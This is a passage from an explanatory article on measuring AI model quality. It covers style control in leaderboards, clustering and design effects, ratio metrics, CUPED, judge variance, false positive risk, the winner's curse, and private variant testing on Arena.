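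Leaderboards try to correct for this with "style control", which Arena introduced in 2024. It adds the differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d)).

Here a and b are the models' scores, d is the difference between the two answers in a style feature such as length, and g is how strongly that difference predicts votes across the whole dataset. The adjusted ranking uses only a and b, so it estimates which model would win if the answers had the same style. Arena's first adjusted ranking moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

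Controlling for features such as formatting can change a model's rank substantially. In Compar:IA's data, controlling for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th place. When Zilinskas and colleagues also controlled for length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Scale AI's September 2025 leaderboard had only 13 models, but it clearly shows the effect of each control.

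| Model on Scale AI's leaderboard | Rank with no control | Loading time controlled | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | All three controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 gained from the formatting control partly because it often returned plain text through the developer interface that Scale AI used. Its low rank therefore reflected how Scale AI accessed the model as well as what the model wrote.

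Surprisingly, the loading-time column shows that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that something it didn't measure could be responsible. The result also doesn't show that slowness is harmless, because both answers load on the same screen and voting for the faster model doesn't spare anyone the wait. In an A/B test, each user waits only for the model they were assigned, so a slow model could lose users even if it would win the vote. Web companies have found that delays of a few hundred milliseconds can reduce revenue.

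Style control removes any part of the preference that correlates with the measured features, whether or not it is superficial. If someone asks for all the side effects of a medicine, the complete answer will be longer, and the control will discount some of its advantage. It will also discount some of the advantage of numbered steps, which are easier to follow than a block of text. A control for length and formatting does not correct for flattery or unjustified confidence. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks, found no sign that the adjustment improved the measurement of capability, and recommend publishing both the adjusted and raw rankings.

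A small gain can disappear or remain depending on what the analysis controls for. In the Compar:IA data, a typical difference in bold text (one standard deviation) raised the odds of winning by 20.4% when the analysis controlled only for formatting, and by 11.0% when it also controlled for length and language. Suppose a new model wins 54% of comparisons and its answers always have that much more bold text than the old model's. Dividing the odds by 1.204 gives an adjusted win rate of 49.4%, so the gain disappears. Dividing by 1.11 gives 51.4%, so about a third of the gain remains, and it isn't obvious which adjustment is right.

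A developer with access to both models can strip the formatting from both sets of answers, or instruct the new model to match the old one's length, and then rerun the comparison. This is better than adjusting the statistics. If the win rate drops from 54% to 50%, presentation probably accounted for the gain, and the team must then decide whether the presentation was useful.

### Interference between arms

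An A/B test assumes that the version one user gets does not affect anyone in the other arm. The textbook by Kohavi and colleagues has a chapter on how this assumption fails through leakage and interference. In AI products, it can fail in several new ways.

Shared work can bias the comparison. Suppose two programmers work on the same code, one with the new model and one with the old. If the new model writes clearer code, the programmer using the old model benefits too, and the test understates the gain. If the new model quickly writes code that is hard to maintain, that programmer may have to fix it, and the test overstates the gain. Assigning each team to a single model removes most of this bias but leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

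Users can also share what they create using a model. People on Meta's apps create AI characters that others can talk to, so a character designed with one version of the model could be used in conversations with the other. In early tests, Nie and colleagues used a fixed set of characters, which should have limited this.

Sharing training data between the arms can also distort the comparison. Meta uses conversations from its live products to train later versions. This doesn't affect a seven-day test if both models stay fixed throughout. But if a team retrains both models during the test on conversations from both arms, the old model learns from the new one's users, and the difference between them will probably shrink. The effect could be substantial. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts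 from older versions. In an A/B test, the first had 10.6% more engagement depth. Keeping each arm's data separate until the test ends avoids the problem.

Test prompts can also leak into the training data. Developers with models on Arena can collect the prompts that visitors submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. A larger share greatly raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks Arena's rankings, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A developer that trains on its own test prompts should expect the same result, so Nie and colleagues keep their evaluation conversations completely separate from their training conversations.

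## Calculating the uncertainty of a preference gain

The worse model can win a fair comparison by luck. The usual formula for a confidence interval allows for this, but it assumes that the comparisons are independent. Comparisons of AI models are rarely independent, because the same users, prompts and judges appear many times. The correct interval is therefore wider than the one the usual formula gives, sometimes two or three times as wide.

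### Standard errors and sample size

The standard error of a win rate p from n independent comparisons is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.5 ÷ √n for n comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The 68.0% preference for GPT-5.4's presentations would have a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 71% if OpenAI's raters made 1,000 comparisons, and from about 50% to 86% if they made 25.

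The formula overstates the error when ties count as half a win, because a tie falls between a win and a loss and so scores vary less than the formula assumes. Suppose a model wins 40% of 1,000 comparisons, ties 30% and loses 30%. The variance of a single score is 0.4 × 1² + 0.3 × 0.5² − 0.55² = 0.1725, compared with 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 from the formula. The standard error of the 55% win rate is therefore 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.6. If the team drops the ties, it has 700 comparisons, a win rate of 57.1% and a standard error of 1.9 points. Both win rates are 3.8 standard errors above 50%, so dropping the ties changes the reported win rate but not the strength of the evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of AI benchmarks, found that Meta's Llama 3 report had used the win-or-lose formula for scores with partial credit, which tends to make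 intervals too wide.

Before running a test, a team should work out whether it could detect the gain it hopes for. The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and 80% is a common target. Suppose the new model's true win rate is 52%. A result is significant at the 95% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. Repeated tests would give results scattered around 52%, so if 52% were exactly at that threshold, only half of the tests would reach it. For 80% to reach it, 52% must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The gain of two points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which requires

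n = 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 4,900 comparisons.

With 1,000 comparisons, the test would detect this gain only about 24% of the time, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the models are equally good.

Gains quickly become impractical to detect as they get smaller. The lowest human win rate among Meta's pre-launch versions was 50.2%, and reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 50.2% from 50% would take about 490,000 independent comparisons.

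### Correlated comparisons

Suppose a team asks five people to judge the same pair of answers for each of 200 prompts, which gives 1,000 judgements. If one answer in a pair contains an obvious mistake, most of the five will choose the other, so the fifth judgement adds little information to the first four.

The design effect is the factor by which this kind of correlation increases the variance. When every cluster (here, a prompt) has the same number of observations, it is

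1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of observations per cluster and r is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, work through the two extremes. If r is 0, the observations are independent and the design effect is 1. If r is 1, everyone in a cluster gives the same verdict, and the whole cluster is worth one observation.

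Suppose r is 0.3 in the example. With a win rate near 50%, two people judging the same prompt would then agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if their choices were unrelated. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 1,000 judgements are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 1.6 points to 2.3. A 54% win rate that seemed to be 2.5 standard errors above 50% is only 1.7 above it. The 95% interval now runs from 49.4% to 58.6%, which includes 50%, so the result is no longer significant.

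The required sample grows by the full design effect.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed for 80% power | Comparisons needed with five judges per prompt and r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 43,100 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 10,800 |
| 54% | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,700 |

Hiring more judges for the same 200 prompts would not help much. Even with unlimited judges, the standard error could not fall below about 1.9 points, because the 200 prompts are a sample. If new prompts are easy to get, it is better to collect one judgement on each of 1,000 different prompts.

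Judges form clusters too. If the same five people each judged all 200 prompts, each person is a cluster of 200 observations. At that size, a correlation of only 0.01 within each cluster would give a design effect of about 3. This could easily arise if one judge likes long answers and another dislikes them.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. The benchmarks score correct answers instead of preferences, so these figures can't be applied directly to a win rate, but they show how much the correction varies between datasets.

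In most A/B tests the clusters are users, since each user stays in one arm and contributes many messages. A team can avoid much of the problem by assigning each conversation to an arm separately. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this in live tests of coding agents, so the same user could rate conversations with several versions. A generous rater then tends to raise the scores in both arms, and most of the effect cancels out. But the team can then no longer measure whether the new model brings users back, because the same users have used both models.

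### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues tested models trained to attract heart reactions and published enough detail for readers to check the calculation. They randomly assigned users to models, but in their appendix they treated each prompt as an independent trial, with 1,000,000 prompts in each arm.

At the baseline rate of 0.1%, the control arm would have 1,000 hearts. A 9.7% lift means 1,097 hearts in the treatment arm, or 97 more. For rare events, the variance of a count roughly equals the count, so the standard error of the difference is about √(1,000 + 1,097) = 46 hearts. The gain is 2.12 standard errors, which gives the published p-value of 0.034. The published interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts.

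With a design effect of D, the gain is 2.12 ÷ √D standard errors. It falls below 1.96 once D exceeds (2.12 ÷ 1.96)², or about 1.17. The 28% lift is 5.87 standard errors before this adjustment, so it remains significant until D reaches about 9.

| Design effect | 95% interval for extra hearts, 9.7% lift | 95% interval for extra hearts, 28% lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | 7 to 187 | 187 to 374 |
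| 2 | −30 to 224 | 148 to 412 |
| 5 | −104 to 298 | 71 to 489 |
| 9 | −172 to 366 | −1 to 561 |

The paper does not report the number of users per arm or how many hearts each user left, so the design effect is unknown. But even a small correlation would raise it to 1.17. If each user sent ten prompts, r would have to be only 0.019.

When reactions are this rare, and no user sends close to a thousand prompts, the design effect is approximately the sum of the squares of each user's hearts, divided by the total number of hearts. If everyone who leaves a heart leaves exactly one, the design effect is 1. If one in ten of them leaves two and the rest leave one, it is (9 × 1² + 1 × 2²) ÷ 11, or about 1.18, and the 9.7% lift is no longer significant. The design effect would reach 9 if, for example, everyone who left any hearts left nine.

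Han and colleagues observe that users often end a conversation by leaving a heart, which probably limits the number of hearts per conversation. But someone who ends one conversation with a heart will presumably end others that way, so the design effect seems likely to be above 1.18. However, each arm had "at least" a million prompts, and any beyond the million used in the calculation would narrow the intervals.

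The 28% lift is therefore probably real, but the evidence for the 9.7% lift is inconclusive on its own. The larger lift supports the smaller one somewhat, since both models had the same kind of training and the one given the smaller dose gained less. Meta could settle this by recalculating both intervals from per-user totals.

### Ratio metrics and percentage lifts

The rate of hearts per message, the share of code edits that programmers keep and the share of conversations that end with a thumbs-up are all ratio metrics. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) uses this term for metrics whose unit of analysis is smaller than the unit of randomisation, such as clicks per page view in a test that randomises users. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that treating one user's sessions as independent underestimates the variance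 of such a metric.

The design-effect formula is only a rough guide here, because real users differ greatly in how active they are. The usual solution is the delta method, which approximates a ratio by a straight line near its average value. For each user, let S be the number of hearts and N the number of messages. If R is the overall rate of hearts per message, then S − R × N is how many more hearts this user left than someone with the same number of messages would on average. For an arm with K users,

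variance of R ≈ variance of (S − R × N) ÷ (K × average N²),

where "average N²" means the square of the average number of messages per user. The calculation needs only two totals per user, so it is fast even with millions of users.

Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data with 1,000 clusters, some with about two observations each and others with about 30. The true standard error was 0.90 percentage points. The delta method gave 0.91, but treating every observation as independent gave 0.52. A supposed 95% interval based on 0.52 would contain the true value only about 75% of the time.

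They also tried a mixed-effects model, a common way to handle clustered data that fits a separate average for each cluster. It estimated the rate as 54.7%, but the true rate was 66.7%. The estimate was too low because the model weighted every cluster equally, while the true rate was an average over all observations, and the larger clusters had higher rates. In a chat product where each user is a cluster, weighting clusters equally describes the average user, and weighting observations equally describes the average message. A team may reasonably care about either, but it should choose before seeing which one favours the new model.

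A percentage lift needs its own interval, because the control rate in its denominator is also uncertain. Dividing Meta's published interval for the 9.7% lift by the control rate of 0.1% gives a range from 0.7% to 18.7%, but this treats the control rate as exact. The delta method, which also assumes independent prompts, gives 0.3% to 19.1%.

Fieller's method, an older alternative, tests each possible lift in turn. To test a lift of 10%, it multiplies the control rate by 1.10 and checks whether the result differs significantly from the treatment rate. The interval contains every lift for which the difference is not significant. For Meta's data, this gives 0.7% to 19.6%, almost the same as the interval above. In simulations by Deng and colleagues, both methods worked well with 200 or more observations per arm, though Fieller's seemed more accurate for some kinds of data in samples of 20.

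When reactions are rare, even a large number of messages can give little information. Suppose each arm has 50,000 messages, and the old model (the control) gets 10 hearts and the new one 15. The lift is 50%. Assuming independent messages, the delta method gives an interval from −70% to +170%, while Fieller's method gives −36% to +323%. Fieller's interval is better because it allows for the possibility that the control's true rate is well below its observed rate, which would make the true lift much larger. If the control rate is so uncertain that it could be zero, Fieller's interval has no finite upper limit, and the team should report the difference in rates instead of a percentage.

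Resampling by user, a form of the bootstrap, avoids most of the algebra. The team randomly draws users from each arm, with replacement, until it has the original number. Some users are drawn more than once and others not at all, but each draw includes all of that user's messages. The team recalculates the lift, repeats the process 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters in the same way. Resampling individual messages would break up the clusters and repeat the original mistake.

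The bootstrap can still fail when there are few users or a few of them dominate the data. Deng and colleagues tested it on the 95th percentile of simulated data, a kind of metric teams use to track their slowest responses. With 100 users, the 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time when the data were well behaved and 86% of the time when they included some extreme values. With 1,000 users, the figures were 95% and 94%.

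### Pairing and CUPED

A team can narrow an interval without collecting more data if two models answer the same questions. The team calculates the difference in the models' scores on each question and then averages those differences, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both models. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference, as much as doubling the number of questions would. A side-by-side preference test already has this advantage, so the calculation matters more when people rate answers separately, for example from one to five. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to three or more models.

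A model gives different answers to the same prompt on different tries. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise. In paired comparisons on many benchmarks, prediction noise was typically larger, so averaging over several answers per question can greatly reduce the uncertainty. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can establish is about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

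Each additional answer to a question reduces the variance of a model's score by less than the one before. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. The team also has to average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question form a cluster.

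Miller advises against making a model more predictable by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time. If it always picks the likelier answer, those rates become 100% and zero. The answers no longer vary between tries, but the gap between the questions is larger.

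In an ordinary A/B test, pairing isn't available because each user has only one model. CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data", uses the user's own past instead. Let Y be the number of messages someone sends during the test and X the number they sent in the weeks before. The team replaces Y with

Y − θ × (X − average X),

where θ is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Suppose users sent 10 messages on average before the test, one user sent 30, and θ is 0.8. The team subtracts 0.8 × 20 = 16 messages from that user's total, since it would have expected about that many extra messages under either model. What remains is the part of the user's activity that their past does not predict.

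This adjustment does not bias the comparison, because the new model can't have affected what users did before they got it. It reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.3 removes 9%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reported a reduction of about 50% on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. That allowed Bing to run a test with half the users or for half as long.

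CUPED should work well for the number of messages or active days in a chat product, because users' habits are fairly stable. It will probably do less for heart reactions, since most users left none before the test and will leave none during it. It can't help with new users, who have no history. Teams must also avoid adjusting for anything users do after the test starts, such as the length of their first conversation, because this could remove part of the effect they want to measure.

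Many technology companies now use the method routinely, but Zhang (2026) warns in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that in some settings the standard variance formulas give severely misleading results after the adjustment. An easy precaution is to run A/A tests on both the original and adjusted metrics.

### Variation between judges

Suppose a team has five annotators, and the new model's win rate varies between annotators of this kind with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The choice of annotators alone then contributes a standard error of 4 ÷ √5, or about 1.8 points. Asking the same five people to judge another 10,000 prompts would not reduce this error.

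Whether this belongs in the interval depends on the claim. If a company wants to know what these five specialists prefer, it can treat them as fixed. If it wants to say that people prefer the new model, the five are a rather small sample. The same issue applies to prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents.

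*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much the choice of language-model judge affects scores. Three judges scored 141 answers from four chat models for safety. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by about half, but would take nine calls per answer instead of one. Running every combination of five wordings and three judges eight times would take 120 calls per answer and reduce the error by only another 5%.

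Messing also used 4,676 battles from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) to test the effect of relying on a single judge. Three language models judged each battle under five wordings of the instructions, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 battles, but with 2,000 battles, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. The extra battles had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one combination, which differed from the average.

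Human judges may differ from one another less or more than these models did. Their differences should affect the win rate less in a test with hundreds of crowdworkers, because no single person has much influence, but could affect it a lot in a test with a handful of trained annotators. Published win rates seldom come with each annotator's results, which would reveal the effect.

Some published intervals leave out even the variation between prompts. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. These intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs each agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing recommends treating an interval based only on repeated attempts as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

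### Intervals for leaderboard ratings

Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point equals about seven Elo points. A 54% win rate therefore implies a lead of 28 Elo points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 50 if it is based on 1,000 independent comparisons. The design effect of 2.2 from the earlier example widens the interval to between −4 and 60.

A leaderboard combines battles between many models, so its intervals usually come from resampling. Zilinskas and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples with replacement from the battles in the Compar:IA data and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to each. The spread of a model's 1,000 ratings gives its interval. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks models from human votes, uses the same procedure.

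Resampling battles treats them as independent, although one visitor may cast dozens of votes and several battles may use the same prompt. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that its ratings make this assumption and that its intervals leave out the effects of generating new answers, retraining the models or changing the judge. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of visual creativity in text-only models, deals with part of the problem by resampling whole tasks. Its intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they cover 90% and will look narrower than the usual 95% intervals. A public leaderboard could resample visitors in the same way if each vote can be traced to a visitor.

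*The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that overlapping intervals make it difficult to tell which of two models is better. Readers often treat such models as tied, but that rule is too strict. Suppose two ratings each have a margin of 10 points either way, and their errors are independent. The margin for their difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. A 17-point lead exceeds that margin, so it is significant even though the intervals overlap.

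*SWE-Duel* (2026), in which coding agents compete head to head, reports an interval for each agent's rating and another for its rank among the 11 competitors.

| Agent in SWE-Duel | 95% interval for rating | 95% interval for rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.30 to 9.48 | 1–5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent | 1.10 to 8.95 | 1–6 |
| GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent | −0.57 to 6.95 | 1–7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent | −1.45 to 3.34 | 4–8 |
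| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | −6.91 to 1.33 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in mini-SWE-agent | −12.57 to −2.45 | 9–11 |

The rating intervals for Claude Opus 4.8 in its two settings overlap slightly. But its rank is between 1 and 6 in mini-SWE-agent and between 7 and 9 in the other setting, so it must have ranked higher in mini-SWE-agent in at least about 95% of the resamples. No two neighbours in the full ranking can be told apart at the 95% level, and each of the top six agents could be anywhere from about first to about seventh. The ranking is therefore much better evidence of which group an agent belongs to than of its exact place.

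The best way to compare two models on a leaderboard is to calculate the difference between their ratings in every resample and use the spread of those differences to measure the uncertainty. This accounts for errors that the two ratings share, for example because both models played the same opponents. Wang points out that a single error bar per model can't do this for every pair. Two versions of one model may behave so similarly that even a small difference between them is clear, while the same difference between unrelated models would be indistinguishable from noise. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the last one should therefore collect direct comparisons between the two instead of inferring the answer from their places on a leaderboard.

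## Investigating gains that are surprisingly large or were picked from many

A 95% confidence interval accounts for chance in a single test that a team planned in advance, but not for how rarely new ideas work or for any other versions the team tried first. Both make a good result less trustworthy than its interval suggests, especially when the gain is large enough to be worth announcing.

### False positive risk

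The false positive risk is the chance that a new version makes no difference, given a significant result. It depends on how often such changes work. People often assume it is only 5% for a result at the 95% level, but that 5% is the chance of getting a significant result when the new version makes no difference.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. Of the 900 that do nothing, 2.5% will look like significant improvements by chance, and another 2.5% like significant losses. That adds 22 or 23 false wins to the 80 real ones, so about 22% of the team's wins are false. The general formula is

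false positive risk = α(1 − s) ÷ (α(1 − s) + power × s),

where s is the share of ideas that work and α is the chance of a false win, here 2.5%. If one idea in three works, the risk is only 6%.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applied the formula to success rates from several companies and the web analyst Avinash Kaushik.

| Source of the success rate | Ideas that work | Risk at 20% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 80% power |
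|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb search | 8% | 59% | 37% | 26% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 53% | 31% | 22% |
| Bing | 15% | 41% | 22% | 15% |
| Avinash Kaushik | 20% | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 20% | 9% | 6% |

The success rates are rough estimates because companies count successes differently and nobody knows the true figures. The risk rises as power falls because the team finds fewer real improvements but just as many false ones.

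A team can estimate its success rate from its past tests. If a share W of them were significant wins, the share of ideas that really worked is about (W − α) ÷ (power − α). With an α of 2.5%, 80% power and 18% wins, that is 0.155 ÷ 0.775, or 20%.

The success rate to assume for AI models depends on what the team is testing. A new release combines many changes and has usually passed internal tests already, so it may well have a 70% chance of being better than the last one. The false positive risk would then be about 1%. A single change to the training recipe is more like a website idea, so the same p-value is weaker evidence that it helped.

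### Twyman's law

Twyman's law is the maxim that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. This is partly because a result is surprising when few similar changes have worked before, and a low success rate raises the false positive risk.

Kohavi and colleagues discuss a web page redesign that seemed to raise the conversion rate, the share of visitors who did what the site wanted, by 337%. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors and the new one had 12 from 75, with a p-value of 0.009. They calculate that a test this small had only about 3% power to detect a 10% lift, which would already be a very large gain. At that power, the false positive risk is 63% even if a third of such ideas work.

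The test had plenty of power to detect a lift of 337%, so the argument depends on such lifts being extremely rare. Kohavi and colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft, and had never seen a conversion gain anywhere near that size.

A small p-value also does not rule out a fault in the test itself. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 tests have a true lift above 10%, and logging faults produce an apparent lift of that size in another 50. Then five out of six such lifts are false. More users would not help, because a logging fault can produce the same lift in a million users as in a thousand.

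What counts as surprisingly large depends on the product. Kohavi and colleagues report in their 2026 paper on statistical power that the average successful experiment at Airbnb search raised conversions by 0.3%, and that lifts above 2% or 3% are rare on websites generally. A new language model changes every answer a chatbot's users see, so a 10% lift is more believable from a new model than from a change to a button. A team with enough past tests of similar changes should compare the result with those.

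### The winner's curse

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on AI leaderboards, traces the idea of the winner's curse to a 1971 study of auctions for oil leases. Each company bids based on an uncertain estimate of how much oil is in the ground. The highest bidder tends to be one that overestimated, so it often pays too much. Picking the model with the highest score has the same problem, because that score probably reflects luck as well as quality.

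Suppose a developer trains ten versions that are all as good as the old model, and tests each in its own 1,000 comparisons. Every true win rate is 50%, and each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest measured win rate will average about 52.4%.

| Equally good versions tested | Average win rate of the best one | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
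|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 5% |
| 5 | 51.8% | 12% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 22% |
| 27 | 53.2% | 50% |
| 50 | 53.6% | 72% |

If all the versions answer the same prompts, they share some of their luck and the effect is smaller.

Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one usually finds a better model. Suppose the true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.58 points. The best of ten versions will measure about 52.9% on average, but its true win rate will average only 50.8%. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the measured gain over 50% by 1² ÷ (1² + 1.58²), or 0.29, which statisticians call shrinkage. In practice, it is hard to know how much the true win rates vary.

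The same thing happens with checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Nie and colleagues evaluated intermediate checkpoints and finished candidates before choosing which model to deploy at Meta. The chosen model's scores in those evaluations are probably a little too high. Its later A/B test doesn't have this bias, because it used new data.

A developer with only one version can still suffer from the winner's curse if it reports only significant results. If the true win rate is 52%, a test with 1,000 comparisons will detect the gain about 24% of the time. When it does, the observed win rate will average 54%, so the reported gain over 50% will average twice the real one.

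A developer can avoid the bias by choosing a version on half of the prompts and reporting its win rate on the other half. But *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that this only works if the developer plans for it. The paper develops a correction for readers who see only the winner's score and don't know how many candidates there were.

A simpler check is to calculate how many versions a developer could have tried before the reported result stopped being significant. If a new model is only as good as the one it is compared with, it will win at least 54% of 1,000 comparisons about 0.57% of the time. The best of four such versions would reach 54% about 2.3% of the time, and the best of five about 2.8%. With the usual 2.5% limit on false wins, a reported 54% is still significant if the developer tried four versions, but not if it tried five.

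### Repeated looks

A team can also be misled by checking one test many times. Suppose two models are equally good, and the team plans to stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 95% level. If it checks at five evenly spaced points, it will declare a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%, and with ten checks, about 19%. The estimated difference will also be too large, because the team stops when the difference happens to be large by chance.

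Choosing among metrics has a similar effect. If a developer tracks 20 unrelated metrics and the new model changes none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement.

The easiest solution is to choose the main metric and the length of the test in advance. Some testing software instead offers "always-valid" p-values, which are meant to remain correct however often people check them. When Kohavi and colleagues tested rounded buttons on SeaWorld's website, they committed to running the test for 42 days and calculating an ordinary p-value at the end. That p-value was 0.20, while the always-valid one from the testing company Optimizely was 0.08. The confidence level Optimizely reported had also risen and fallen during the test, although according to its documentation it should only rise. Optimizely explained that the system resets when it detects seasonal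 changes. Teams that rely on such software should run A/A tests on it first.

### Private variants on Arena

Public leaderboards raise the same issue, because readers may not know how many versions a developer tried. On Arena, developers could see the scores of several variants privately and publish only the model they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image-understanding leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard.

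The paper's simulation suggested that testing 20 variants would raise the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gave 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena put the bias at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

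The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the reply, distinguishes variants that are better from variants that scored higher by luck. It argues that only the gain from luck counts as bias, because helping developers find better models is part of a leaderboard's job.

LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck is plausible. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 Elo points. The best of 50 equally good models would then gain about 14 Elo points on average. But the bias is larger with fewer votes. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had margins of error of about 20 Elo points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points on average. This could move a model up several places on a crowded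 leaderboard, but it is far less than 50 or 100 points.

Real differences between variants can be larger. The researchers also entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than the combined margin of error, so Arena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

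LMArena is right that this is not statistical bias, but it can still make comparisons between developers unfair. A developer that tries 27 variants can pick the one that best suits Arena's voters, while a developer that enters a single model cannot. The winning variant may also differ from the model released to the public. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the downloadable version separately and said they would change their policies.

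Some of the rules have since changed. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a "preliminary" tag on September 18, 2025. The tag applies to any model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, and stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes.

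Fresh votes reduce the bias in proportion to their share of the votes behind the score. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones, about 60% of the original bias remains, whereas a score from fresh votes alone would have none of it.

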